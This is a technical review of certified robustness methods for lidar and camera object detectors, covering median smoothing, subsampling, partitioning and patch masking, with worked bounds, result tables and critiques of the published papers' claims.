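Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes into bins by label and by location in a three-by-three grid, then order the boxes in each bin by position, so that they can compare the same car across every noisy copy. An extra dog in one copy then doesn't change the order of the cars. Where a copy has fewer boxes than others, the method fills the gaps with infinite values. If a car is missing from too many copies, its upper bound becomes infinite and the car loses its certificate.

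These infinite values could also help prove that a place will stay empty. If nearly all copies leave a bin empty, even the lower percentile is infinite, so no attack within the budget can make the smoothed detector output a box there. Chiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total number of boxes an attack could produce, but they don't certify individual places. A lidar version could use a bin for the stretch of road just ahead, although with Gaussian noise the proof would still cover only attacks that move existing points.

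The test of the method ran the image detector YOLOv3 on 2,000 noisy copies of each of 5,000 photographs. A separate network removed most of the noise before detection. The attack budget was small, about enough to change one colour value in one pixel by 92 on a scale of 0 to 255. Certified average precision is a lower limit on average precision under any attack within that budget.

| Version of YOLOv3 | Average precision, clean | Certified average precision |
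|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 48.7 | – |
| Smoothed, no bins, sorted by confidence | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Smoothed, no bins, sorted by position | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| Smoothed, bins by label and location, sorted by position | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| Same, without noise removal | 9.5 | 0.4 |

Even the best version lost a third of its clean average precision, and its certified average precision was only a small part of what remained. The image classifier of Cohen and colleagues kept most of its accuracy at a larger radius but, unlike YOLOv3, it had been trained with noise. Two other detectors were more accurate than YOLOv3 without smoothing but did worse with it, with certified average precision of 1.7 and 1.5.

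Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed YOLOv3 within the budget and reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1 percent. They conclude that the bound is probably loose. But the attack was fairly weak, using 20 steps and five random copies to estimate each gradient, so a stronger one might have lowered that share further.

### Certifying the car ahead

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) extends median smoothing to 3D boxes and to detectors that combine a camera with a lidar. The certificate covers only attacks that turn the car ahead by up to 30 degrees either way or place it 10 to 15 metres away, so it does not cover even a single spoofed lidar point.

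For rotation, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of angles into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees and simulate the camera image and the point cloud at each step.
2. Make 1,000 noisy copies of each image and point cloud, and run the detector on them. The noise can have a different strength for the image (σ_x) and the points (σ_p).
3. Calculate M_x and M_p, the furthest that the image and the point cloud at any angle can be from those at the nearest simulated step.
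4. At each step, find the percentile q of the detector's confidence, with q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).
5. Take the lowest of these values over all steps. The smoothed detector's confidence can't fall below it at any angle in the range.

As in *TPC*, each step only has to cover the small gap to the next one. The same calculation with an upper and a lower percentile gives a range for each of the box's seven coordinates.

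In step 3, Huang and colleagues calculate M_x and M_p from the two ends of each small step and assume, without proof, that no angle in between produces a larger difference. In the longer preprint of *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) say this is hard to prove and support it with measurements on camera images, but not on point clouds.

Point clouds are harder to certify because, as a car turns, a ray that hit near its edge can miss it and hit a wall 5 metres behind. If σ_p is 25 centimetres, this jump is 20 times σ_p, and q drops almost to zero. With 1,000 copies per step and an overall confidence of 95 percent, the method cannot certify a lidar-only detector unless neighbouring point clouds differ by less than about 0.6 metres in total. The certificates therefore depend on simulated scans that change very smoothly as the car turns, which real scans may not do.

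The procedure also needs the true box and a version of the scene at every angle. A car on the road has neither, so Huang and colleagues intend the certification as a check before deployment.

### How the overlap bound works

The ranges for the seven coordinates still have to yield a minimum IoU. Checking combinations of extremes isn't enough, because the worst heading may lie in the middle of its range. Huang and colleagues divide the smallest possible overlap by the largest possible combined volume:

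IoU ≥ h₁ × (l_min × w_min − A_min) / (V_true + V_max − h₂ × (l_max × w_max − A_max))

Here l and w are the smallest and largest possible length and width of the predicted box. V_true is the volume of the true box, and V_max is the volume of the largest possible predicted box. The smallest box overlaps the true one vertically by at least h₁, and the largest by at least h₂. To get A_min, the method draws an outline around every position and heading the smallest box could have, then measures the ground area inside the outline but outside the true box. A_max is the same measurement for the largest box.

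Suppose a car is 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and only its forward position is uncertain, by 25 centimetres either way. The outline extends 25 centimetres beyond the car at both ends, so A is 0.5 × 2 = 1 square metre. The bound is 1.5 × (8 − 1) / (12 + 12 − 10.5) = 0.78. The IoU can't actually fall below 0.88, because the box can stick out at only one end at a time.

Uncertainty about the heading loosens the bound much more. If the position is exact but the heading may be off by up to 5 degrees in either direction, the formula gives a minimum IoU of 0.64, although the true minimum is 0.90. This helps explain why no detector had any certified scenes in the rotation tests once the IoU threshold reached about 0.6, which is below the 0.7 that KITTI uses for cars.

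### Results in 62 scenes

Huang and colleagues tested five detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, using 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for changes in distance. The scenes vary in car colour and in whether buildings and pedestrians are present, but they all come from 15 places in one simulated town, so they are far from independent. All five detectors had been trained with noise, and all found the car in every scene before any attack.

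The table shows results for rotations of up to 30 degrees, as percentages of the 62 scenes. A detection counts if the confidence exceeds 0.8, and a box counts if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. The "tested" columns give the smoothed detector's result at the worst of 6,000 angles.

| Detector | Input | Detection, tested | Detection, certified | Box, tested | Box, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
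| MonoCon | Camera | 81 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Camera and lidar | 50 | 50 | 98 | 53 |
| FocalsConv | Camera and lidar | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Camera and lidar | 94 | 99.7 | 100 | 0 |

Only CLOCs received both kinds of certificate, for detection in 31 of the 62 scenes and for the box in 33. As few as two scenes may have received both. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues highlight certified detection in all scenes and certified boxes in 53 percent, but the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs. The certified rate of 99.7 percent for MVX-Net must be a mistake, because it is higher than the tested result, which a guaranteed minimum can't exceed, and 99.7 percent of 62 isn't a whole number of scenes.

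A detection certificate can mean little without a certificate for the box. The certification method considers only the most confident box of the right class, wherever it is. FocalsConv, for example, reported a car with high confidence at every angle, but in each scene its box had an IoU of 0.5 or less at some angle.

MVX-Net also has no certified boxes, but for a different reason. Its boxes passed the test in every scene, but the proof was too weak to confirm this. Huang and colleagues point out that the certified and tested rates are much closer for detection.

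When the car could be anywhere from 10 to 15 metres ahead, CLOCs had certified detections in 61 percent of scenes and certified boxes in 48 percent. MVX-Net had certified detections in 85 percent but no certified boxes, and SECOND again had neither. Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors improves robustness, but FocalsConv, which also combines camera and lidar, had no certificates over this range, while the camera-only MonoCon had certified detections in 27 percent of scenes.

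### Why the lidar-only detector scored zero

SECOND's certified detection rate of zero depends heavily on the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the preprint reports certified detections in 63 percent of scenes for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

The noise itself seems to lower SECOND's confidence. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, its confidence stayed above 0.5 in every scene without smoothing and with σ at 0.25, but in only 58 percent of scenes with σ at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the published paper reports a drop from 19 percent of scenes without smoothing to none with it. The preprint's detailed table gives zero in both cases, so the comparison at 0.8 is less reliable.

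Smoothing helped at larger angles. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, SECOND kept its confidence above 0.5 in 100 percent of scenes when σ was 0.25, but in only 3 percent without smoothing. Smoothing made its confidence steadier, but at a level below the 0.8 threshold used in the main results. Huang and colleagues suggest that SECOND fails where objects such as benches or grass are close to the car. Noise of 25 centimetres would blur the gap between the car and these objects, and a camera could help to separate them.

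The preprint's main results show certified boxes for SECOND in all 62 scenes for rotations of up to 20 degrees and in none for 25 degrees or more. But in a separate comparison on 15 of the same scenes, the preprint reports no certified boxes for SECOND even at 10 degrees. These results can't both be right if the settings were the same, so the best evidence for a certified lidar-only box needs to be rechecked.

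## What do subsampling and partitioning prove about added and removed points?

Subsampling and partitioning can guarantee a classifier's label when an attacker adds or removes points, which certificates from Gaussian smoothing don't cover. The guarantee holds up to a certain number of changed points, regardless of how far they move. Subsampling takes a vote over random subsets of the point cloud, and partitioning takes a vote over fixed groups of points. For an object with 10,000 points, a unanimous vote guarantees the label against about 440 added points with random subsets of 16 points, or 200 with 400 fixed groups, wherever the attacker puts them. Almost all the evidence comes from classifiers of single objects, and a literature search found no certificate of this kind for a 3D detector.

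### Voting over random subsets

Liu and colleagues designed PointGuard to work with any classifier. It draws k points at random from the point cloud and classifies them as if they were the whole object. It repeats this many times and outputs the most common label.

Suppose an object has n points and the attacker adds t more. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of the original points and C(n+t,k) ways to choose k from all of them. A random subset therefore avoids every added point with probability

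q = C(n,k) / C(n+t,k)

The subsets that avoid the added points are exactly the subsets of the original object, so they vote as they did before the attack. Let p₁ be the top label's share of the votes before the attack and p₂ the runner-up's. Afterwards, the top label still has at least q × p₁. In the worst case, every subset with an added point votes for the runner-up, which then has q × p₂ + (1 − q). The top label stays ahead if

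q × p₁ > q × p₂ + (1 − q), which is the same as p₁ − p₂ > 1/q − 1

For an object with n = 10,000 points and subsets of k = 16, if the attacker adds 100 points, q is 0.85, and the label is safe if it leads by more than 17 percentage points. With 300 added points, the lead must exceed 61 percentage points. With 442, it must be 99.9 percentage points, and with 443 even a unanimous vote is not enough. This limit is about 0.7 × n/k, so smaller subsets give larger guarantees.

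There are too many possible subsets to classify them all, so Liu and colleagues used 10,000 random ones to calculate a lower bound for p₁ and an upper bound for p₂, with at most a 0.01 percent chance of error. Even if all 10,000 subsets agree, the bounds only show that p₁ exceeds p₂ by at least 99.7 percentage points, which lowers the limit from 442 to 441 points.

### Removing and moving points

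An attacker who removes points creates no new subsets and can only eliminate old ones. Let d be the share of the original subsets that contain none of the r removed points:

d = C(n−r,k) / C(n,k)

In the worst case, every eliminated subset had voted for the top label, which still wins if p₁ − p₂ > 1 − d. If every possible subset gave the same label, removing points could never change the output as long as k points remained. Sampling can't prove that all subsets agree, but the 99.7-percentage-point lead guarantees that the label won't change if up to about 3,100 of the 10,000 points are removed.

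Moving a point eliminates some subsets and creates equally many new ones. The top label can lose a share 1 − d of the votes and the runner-up can gain as much, so the lead must exceed 2(1 − d), with d calculated using r as the number of moved points. A unanimous vote guarantees the label for up to 423 moved points, no matter how far they move.

The simple argument gives the same limit for added points as Liu and colleagues' theorem. For moved points, their theorem guarantees the label against more changes than the rule of counting each moved point as a removal plus an addition. That rule gives a limit of only 221 moved points, half the limit for added points. Liu and colleagues also proved that nobody can raise their theorem's limits without knowing more about the classifier.

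### Voting over fixed groups

PointGuard's certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, removed this chance by replacing the random subsets with a fixed division of the points:

1. Write each point's coordinates as text and apply MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a large, random-looking number.
2. Divide that number by m and use the remainder to assign the point to one of m groups.
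3. Classify each group that contains any points.
4. Output the label with the most votes, breaking ties in a fixed order.

A point's group depends only on its own coordinates, so an added or removed point affects one group. In the worst case, that group switches its vote from the top label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. A moved point can affect both the group it leaves and the group it joins, which reduces the lead by up to four. If M₁ and M₂ are the votes for the top two labels, the output can't change as long as the number of changed points is at most

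(M₁ − M₂) / 2 for added or removed points, and (M₁ − M₂) / 4 for moved points

If 300 of 400 groups vote "car" and 60 vote "van", the label is safe against 120 added points, 120 removed points or 60 moved points. A unanimous vote of 400 groups covers 200 added or removed points, or 100 moved ones. These figures assume that the leading label wins ties. If the runner-up wins them, the lead counts as one vote smaller.

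An attacker who knows the grouping rule can choose coordinates that send each false point to a different group. The guarantee still holds because it already covers the worst case, in which every changed point flips as many votes as possible.

Fixing the random seed would also make PointGuard deterministic. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried this and got low certified accuracy, because with a fixed seed one added point can, in the worst case, affect every subset. With random sampling, this is so unlikely that the guarantee's small chance of error allows for it.

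In lidar, a false point usually replaces a real one on the same ray, so it counts as a moved point rather than an added one. For a unanimous vote, PointGuard's limit falls only from 442 added points to 423 moved points, but PointCert's falls by half.

### How much accuracy the methods certify

Both research teams tested their methods on ModelNet40, the collection of computer-designed objects, with PointNet as the classifier. The table shows certified accuracy and the lead over the runner-up class that the formulas require. For PointCert, the lead is a share of its 400 groups.

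| Method | Points per object | Change | Required lead | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | 50 removed | 33% | 73.4% |
| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | 30 moved | 42% | 69.7% |
| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | 100 removed | 55% | 64.3% |
| PointGuard, k = 16 | 2,048 | 150 removed | 71% | 53.5% |
| PointCert, 400 groups | 10,000 | 50 moved | 50% | 79% |
| PointGuard, k = 256 | 10,000 | 50 moved | 145% | 0% |

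In the four rows with subsets of 16, certified accuracy falls steadily as the required lead rises, whichever kind of change the attacker makes. The lead needed to certify against 30 moved points is also enough for 45 added or 68 removed points, so the 69.7 percent certified accuracy applies to those attacks too. PointCert's 79 percent also holds for 100 added or 100 removed points.

An undefended PointNet classified no objects correctly when an attacker moved 30 points. The filtering defense DUP-Net was 76.1, 67.7 and 57.7 percent accurate in tests where an attacker removed 50, 100 and 150 points. PointGuard's guaranteed accuracy is only 3 to 4 percentage points lower, and it holds against every removal attack of the same size.

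Liu and colleagues also report that Gaussian smoothing certified no objects against 30 moved points, but their settings made this inevitable. They assumed that a point could move across the whole space, a distance of 3.46, and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Certifying against even one such move requires a radius of almost seven standard deviations, and 100,000 noisy copies allow at most 3.8.

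### Why PointGuard scored zero

PointGuard certifies nothing at 50 moved points because its subsets are too large. Zhang, Jia and colleagues set the subset size, k, to 256 so that PointGuard and PointCert would have similar accuracy without an attack. At that size, even a unanimous vote covers only 26 moved points. They still present PointCert's 79 percent against PointGuard's zero as evidence that PointCert is much better.

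With subsets of 16 points, the limit would be 423 moved points, more than four times PointCert's limit. Zhang, Jia and colleagues confirm in an appendix that PointGuard tolerates more changed points when k is very small, but its accuracy without an attack is then much lower than PointCert's.

PointGuard's votes should be similar whether an object has 2,048 points or 10,000, because 16 random points from its surface look much the same either way. By a rough calculation, the vote lead that covered 30 moved points out of 2,048 would cover about 147 out of 10,000. PointGuard would then certify about 70 percent of objects at a level where PointCert can certify none, while PointCert would do better at 50 moved points. This estimate assumes equally well-trained classifiers and still needs to be tested.

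PointCert's groups contain about 25 points each, which may help explain its higher accuracy at 50. But the groups shrink when an attacker removes points, while PointGuard's subsets always have k points. PointGuard was more accurate in tests where the attacker removed thousands of points.

### The cost in accuracy and the gain from training

Both methods have to recognise an object from a small fraction of its points. Liu and colleagues found that PointGuard's accuracy without an attack was slightly below that of an undefended classifier. Smaller subsets lowered this accuracy further, but certified accuracy then fell more slowly as the number of changed points grew. PointCert involves the same trade-off, because using more groups lets it tolerate more changed points but leaves fewer points in each group, which makes each group harder to classify. Both papers show these losses in accuracy in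 graphs without stating the percentages.

A classifier trained on whole objects does poorly on subsets, so Liu and colleagues trained theirs on random subsets, which substantially raised certified accuracy. Training on noisy inputs serves the same purpose in Gaussian smoothing.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues compared three ways of preparing a classifier for PointCert. Training it on the small groups worked best, and using a standard classifier unchanged worked worst. Adding a completion network, which estimates the whole object from each group, in front of a standard classifier ranked second. This option suits a customer who can't retrain the classifier. The completion network worked better when it was trained for correct labels as well as accurate shapes.

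PointCert's certified accuracy also depends on how it divides the points into groups. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues replaced the MD5 hash with a simpler rule based on the average of a point's coordinates, the groups became less equal in size and certified accuracy fell.

Voting also takes time. PointGuard runs the classifier 10,000 times for each object, though on only 16 points each time. PointCert runs it at most 400 times and took less than 0.51 seconds per object.

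### Counting regions instead of points

PointGuard becomes less useful as the attacker adds more points, even if they are all in one place. Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues, in *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, therefore sampled voxels instead of points. Their method divides the space around the object into voxels, picks k of the occupied ones at random and classifies the points inside them.

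The guarantee has the same form as PointGuard's for moved points, with voxels in place of points. If an object occupies 500 voxels and each vote uses 16 of them, a unanimous vote guarantees that the result stays the same when an attacker changes up to 20 voxels. This holds however many points the attacker adds within those voxels.

Denipitiyage and colleagues tested the method on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects, with 1,024 points per object. The attacks added up to three clusters of up to 200 points each, or small objects of up to 500 points. On ModelNet40, voxels with sides of 0.1 gave the best results. The method and PointGuard did about equally well against an added object of fewer than 75 points, but only PointGuard lost accuracy when the object had more. On ScanObjectNN, the method's advantage disappeared when each cluster had 200 points, possibly because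 the clusters spread over too many voxels.

These accuracies were measured in tests, not certified. The attacks targeted an undefended PointNet, so the experiments don't show how well the method would withstand an adaptive attack.

### Grouping points by frequency

An attacker can exploit the counting by shifting every point by a millimetre. Every point then counts as moved, and the guarantees of PointGuard and PointCert no longer apply. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, tried to cover such attacks with a vote over groups. Their method, FreqCert, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. It forms the groups as follows:

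1. Link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours.
2. Compute 128 patterns of variation over these links, from those that change slowly across the object to those that change quickly. They play the same role as the waves of different frequencies that make up a sound.
3. Find the pattern in which each point has the largest value. This is the point's dominant frequency.
4. Divide the frequencies into 32 overlapping bands, and draw 128 points for each band, favouring points whose dominant frequency is near the band's centre.

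A classifier labels each of the 32 groups, and the majority label becomes the prediction. Slowly varying patterns describe the overall shape, and quickly varying ones describe fine detail, which is easier for an attacker to alter.

Zhou, Wang and Chen report certified accuracy above zero up to a combined displacement of 0.12 on ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per object. For a car measuring 4 by 2 by 1.5 metres, whose corners are 2.36 metres from its centre, that would be a combined displacement of about 28 centimetres, or 9 millimetres per point. Certified accuracy fell faster on ScanObjectNN.

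The published proof does not support these certificates. It relies on each group keeping its label as long as the displacement is small enough to leave each point in its group. But the points have still moved, so the classifier may label the group differently. PointGuard and PointCert avoid this problem by counting only the votes of subsets or groups that the attacker hasn't touched, but a slight shift of every point leaves no group untouched.

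There is also an algebraic error. According to the proof, a point can change groups only if it moves at least gΔλ/(4√K). Here g is the distance from the point's dominant frequency to the nearest band centre, Δλ is a gap between neighbouring frequencies, and K is the number of patterns. Adding up this limit over several points gives the combined displacement

R = Δλ / (4√K) × √(Σg²)

The paper instead has

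R = Δλ√K / 8 × √(Σg²)

This is K/2 times larger, or 64 times with 128 patterns. If the experiments used the printed formula, correcting it would reduce the radius from 0.12 to about 0.002, even if the rest of the proof were sound.

Zhou, Wang and Chen's comparison with Gaussian smoothing is also doubtful. In their experiments, smoothing certified nothing beyond a displacement of 0.02, but Chu, Li and Li had already used it to certify 77.3 percent of ModelNet40 objects at a displacement of 0.1, with 256 points per object. The weak result is therefore probably due to how Zhou, Wang and Chen set up the smoothing, including their use of noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the radius of an object.

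FreqCert may still be a useful empirical defense. Under a PGD attack with a combined displacement of 1.25, PointNet's accuracy was 78.9 percent with FreqCert, 74.8 percent with DUP-Net and 74.1 percent with IF-Defense. Under the AdvPC attack, the three accuracies were within 0.5 percentage points of one another.

### Sampling the camera and the lidar separately

Many cars combine lidar with cameras, and an attacker might tamper with both. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends voting over random subsets to models with several kinds of input. It repeatedly draws k₁ elements from one input and k₂ from the other, and runs the model on both samples. If the two samples avoid the attacker's changes with probabilities d₁ and d₂, both avoid them with probability d₁d₂. To certify a prediction against altered elements, the lead in the vote must be at least 2(1 − d₁d₂).

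Sampling each input separately lets a defender take fewer elements from the one that is easier to attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on road segmentation with the KITTI Road dataset, where a model labels each pixel of a street image as free road or not. The inputs were a camera image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels, and each sample kept 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. By their formula, the result of a truly unanimous vote holds with up to 322 altered depth pixels if the camera image is untouched, but with only up to 35 altered camera pixels if the depth image is untouched.

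The actual limits were lower because the experiments used only 100 samples per scene, too few to establish a near-perfect lead. The guarantee also must hold for all of an image's certified pixels at once, which requires stronger evidence for each one. The method certified more pixels than an earlier one that samples from both inputs as a single pool.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method on emotion recognition from video and sound. When an attacker could alter 8 image frames and 8 audio frames, the method certified correct answers for more than 40 percent of the clips, while the earlier method certified none. With 10 image frames and 10 audio frames, certified accuracy was zero for altered frames, above 40 percent for added frames and above 60 percent for removed frames.

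The zero is again partly due to the settings. Certifying a clip against ten altered frames of each kind requires a lead of 93 percentage points, and 100 samples can't establish a lead that large even if they all agree. More samples might have certified some clips.

Road segmentation is the closest of these tasks to lidar detection, but the two differ considerably. A depth image has a fixed grid of pixels, so the model never has to handle a varying number of points. The model also labels each pixel instead of finding objects and placing boxes around them.

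### No point-count certificate for a 3D detector

The closest certificate for a 3D detector, by Huang and colleagues, uses Gaussian noise and covers only rotations of the car ahead and changes in its distance. They think it would be straightforward to extend to several objects if the boxes are first matched across the noisy copies, but it still would not cover added or removed points. The ATLAS benchmark by Zhang, Panse and colleagues includes such changes, but it measures how often attacks succeed and does not prove a limit.

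The mathematics doesn't rule out a certificate for boxes. The argument for random subsets can also bound a median, much as Chiang and colleagues did with Gaussian noise. If an attacker adds t points, the median of a box coordinate over all subsets stays between two percentiles of its values before the attack:

lower percentile = 1 − 1/(2q), upper percentile = 1/(2q)

With 10,000 points, 100 added points and subsets of 16, these are the 41st and 59th percentiles. Fixed groups would work similarly. If 400 groups each produced a box, 50 added points could change at most 50 boxes, so the median would stay roughly between the 150th and 250th original values.

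Either version would need a detector that finds the same car in most of the subsets or groups, and a way to match the detector's boxes across them. This is much harder than classifying a ModelNet40 object from a subset of 16 points that all lie on it, because most points in a street scan lie on the road and buildings.

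## Do the guarantees cover a real spoofer, and what would wider ones cost?

None of the published guarantees covers the spoofing attacks that researchers have carried out on real lidars. If the guarantees for added and removed points were extended to street scenes, the number of changes they could cover would depend on how many points the object returns. For a car with 100 points, they could cover at most 29 added points, about half of what a spoofer reliably added in 2019. A guarantee against any change within one sector of the scan could hold regardless of the number of points, but it would protect only the objects outside that sector.

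### A street scan with one distant car

Suppose a scan has 120,000 points and 100 of them lie on a car, which is roughly the number Hau and colleagues counted on an average KITTI car 30 metres away. The following figures are calculated from the published formulas, not measured on a detector, and ignore sampling error.

The detector decides whether there is a car at a given place by a vote over random subsets of the scan. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to survive an attack only if more than half of the subsets avoid the added points. If each subset keeps 20 percent of the scan, about 20 points remain on the car. A subset then avoids one added point with probability 0.8, and all of three added points with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. With a fourth point the probability drops to 0.41, so the guarantee no longer holds.

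To cover more points, the subsets have to be smaller. Fixed groups also have to be smaller, because each added point can spoil one group, so covering 60 points takes 120 groups.

| Added points to cover | Largest random subset | Subset's points on the car | Fixed groups needed | Group's points on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24,800 (21%) | 21 | 6 | 17 |
| 60 | 1,386 (1.2%) | 1.2 | 120 | 0.8 |
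| 200 | 416 (0.35%) | 0.35 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 4,200 | 20 (0.02%) | 0.02 | 8,400 | 0.01 |

At the 2019 budget of 60 points, 31 percent of the random subsets contain no points from the car, and this rises to 98 percent at a budget of 4,200 points.

Losing points also makes a car look farther away, because the number of points on a car falls with the square of its distance. Keeping 20 percent of them makes it look 2.2 times as far away, and keeping 1.2 percent, 9 times. Detectors already struggle with sparse scans. Chandorkar and colleagues found them vulnerable to point removal on nuScenes, whose lidar has 32 beams, and they blame the sparse data.

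An imaginary detector that recognised a car from a single point would do better, but not by much. If each subset keeps a share p of the scan and the attacker adds t points, this detector still reports the car as long as

(1 − p)^t × (1 − (1 − p)^100) > 1/2

The first factor is the share of subsets that avoid the added points, and the second is the share that contain at least one point of the car. Larger subsets raise the second factor and lower the first. The best compromise is for each subset to keep about 1.5 percent of the scan, which covers 29 added points. With fixed groups, about 60 groups works best and would typically cover 18 added points.

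For random subsets, the ceiling is always about 29 percent of the object's own points. Over the whole KITTI dataset, Hau and colleagues found an average of 478 points per car, 206 per pedestrian and 174 per cyclist, which gives ceilings of about 140, 60 and 51. Real detectors need more than one point, so the guarantee covers fewer added points. If a detector needs 20, the guarantee covers two added points for the car with 100 points and fewer than 50 for an average car 5 to 10 metres ahead, which has about 2,000 points.

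A guarantee that covers changes to two or three points has some value. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report that adding or moving a single point out of 10,000 can substantially reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy. But a spoofer who can add three points to a street scan can usually add many more.

### When two streets give the same scan

Better voting schemes or better detectors might raise these ceilings, but some limits apply to every method that uses one lidar scan.

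Suppose a detector is guaranteed not to report a car on an empty stretch of road, even if an attacker changes up to 200 points. If a real car with 150 points drives onto that stretch, the new scan differs from the old one by about 150 points. That is within the guarantee, so the detector must miss the car. The same applies to the average KITTI car beyond about 25 metres. Close to the sensor, the guarantee would make the detector miss only cars that are almost completely hidden.

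The guarantees also fall short against point removal. They tolerate more removed points than added ones, and a nearly unanimous vote over subsets containing 20 percent of the points would cover the loss of 26 of the car's 100 points. But jamming has erased 93 to 100 percent of a pedestrian's points on a real road.

Suppose two streets are identical except that, in a certain direction, one has a car and the other has only bare road. An attacker who removes every point in that direction makes the two scans identical. Any detector that uses only the scan must then give the same answer for both streets, so it either misses the real car or reports one on the empty street, and no proof can guarantee a correct answer in both cases.

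The scan would still contain a gap, and a system could treat every gap as a possible object. Hau and colleagues searched 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found an empty region behind 597 of 607 objects, so objects leave traces beyond their own points. But a gap doesn't show what stands in it, and ordinary scans contain many gaps. An attacker can also scatter the erased points to random distances, which fills the gap with noise. Against total removal, a lidar alone could therefore guarantee at most an alarm, without a bounding box for the object.

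### What a second sensor or earlier scans could add

A camera can distinguish the two streets if the attacker does not attack it too. The system would have to treat the camera's detections as separate evidence, though, because mixing camera data into the lidar features helped LoGoNet little in the ATLAS benchmark. An attacker may also target both sensors, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier attacks that fooled camera-lidar systems.

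Another option is to use a second lidar. Flinchbaugh, Larson and Thornton point out that many autonomous vehicles already carry several lidars with overlapping fields of view. If an attacker can reach only one of two lidars, jamming can't hide an object from a car that reports everything either lidar sees. But the car would also report every phantom the attacker creates on one sensor. Requiring both lidars to agree blocks the phantoms but lets the attacker hide objects again. With three lidars that all see the same place, a majority vote would protect against both attacks. These defences assume that only one sensor is under attack, but a beam wide enough to cover one lidar on a roof may also reach the one next to it.

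Earlier scans help if they date from before the attack. In the road tests by Sato and colleagues, jamming hid a pedestrian in nearly every scan as the car approached from 70 metres to 20. At 60 km/h, a car covers that distance in three seconds, or 30 scans. For clean scans to outvote the jammed ones, the memory would have to include more than 30 scans from before the attack, when the car was up to 120 metres away. At that distance, a pedestrian would return two or three points.

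A system could instead keep every object in memory until it detects that the location is empty. This would cover jamming that starts after the first detection, but not jamming that starts before the object comes into range. It would also keep phantom objects in memory, and the stored position of a walking pedestrian would be several metres off after three seconds.

### Guarantees against a patch in an image

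The calculations so far let the attacker change points anywhere in the scan, but most spoofing lasers have affected only one sector of it. Research on camera images has long used a similar restriction, in which the attacker may change every pixel inside one patch and none outside it.

This restriction allows much stronger proofs. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, classified images from blocks of adjacent pixels instead of randomly scattered ones, which let them certify far more images. Suppose an image has 100 columns, the patch covers 5 of them, and each vote classifies the image from 10. The patch touches 14 percent of the possible votes if those 10 columns are adjacent, but 42 percent if they are scattered at random.

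This kind of vote suits a classifier, because every block can contain evidence for the image's one label. In a street scene, only the blocks that contain the car can vote for it, so the certified image detectors work differently.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs a second network alongside an ordinary detector. This network estimates where objects are, and each of its features depends on a region only 33 pixels square, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of them. If the network finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm. For a certified object, the proof guarantees that the system either detects at least part of it or raises an alarm.

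Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, removed the need for an alarm:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides it into two parts. Blank out each part in turn, which gives 120 altered images.
2. Run an ordinary detector on the original and on all the altered images.
3. Discard a box from an altered image if more than 60 percent of it lies inside a box from the original.
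4. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, and output them together with the boxes from the original.

If the whole patch lies on one side of some line, blanking that side removes the attacker's influence. Suppose the detector finds the object in what is left, and less than 60 percent of the box it draws lies outside the object. Whatever the attacker does, that box then either stays in the output, perhaps merged into a larger one, or is replaced by a box from the original input that also overlaps the object.

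The table shows the percentage of objects in KITTI's camera images that each method certified against a square patch covering 1 percent of the image. In both columns, an object can count as certified even if its predicted class is wrong.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 24.2 | 82.6 |
| Close to the object | 8.3 | 49.0 |
| Touching the object's box | 0.7 | 10.3 |

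Both methods reduced average precision on clean images only from 93.2 to 93.0. But an object counts as certified if a box overlaps it at all, which is much weaker than KITTI's usual standard. On the VOC dataset, a stricter version of ObjectSeeker guaranteed an IoU of 0.5 for 48 percent of objects, and only against distant patches.

DetectorGuard's false alarms could also be a nuisance in a car. In Xiang and Mittal's KITTI tests, it raised one on 1.7 percent of clean images. At ten images a second, that would average one about every six seconds, although they would probably come in clusters.

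### Leaving out sectors of a lidar scan

A literature search found no lidar version of either method, but the masking idea carries over fairly directly. Suppose the attacker can change anything within one sector up to 20 degrees wide. The defender makes 36 copies of the scan and deletes a different 30-degree sector from each, starting at 0 degrees, 10 degrees, 20 degrees and so on around the circle. Any 20-degree sector lies completely inside at least one deleted sector, so at least one copy contains no trace of the attack, whether it added 200 points or erased 9,000.

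Such a guarantee would cover the sector widths in many experiments on real sensors, but not the widest laser injections or the interference attack that surrounded the sensor with false points.

Deleting a sector also removes every object inside it. A 30-degree sector is 5 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres and 16 metres wide at 30 metres, enough to contain the whole road. Most objects fit inside the attacked sector. An attacker can aim at any of these, and the only altered scan that leaves out the attack then leaves out the object too. Xiang and colleagues exclude this case for images because nobody can detect an object that is completely covered. Complete coverage is an extreme case for a patch but the normal one for a jammer.

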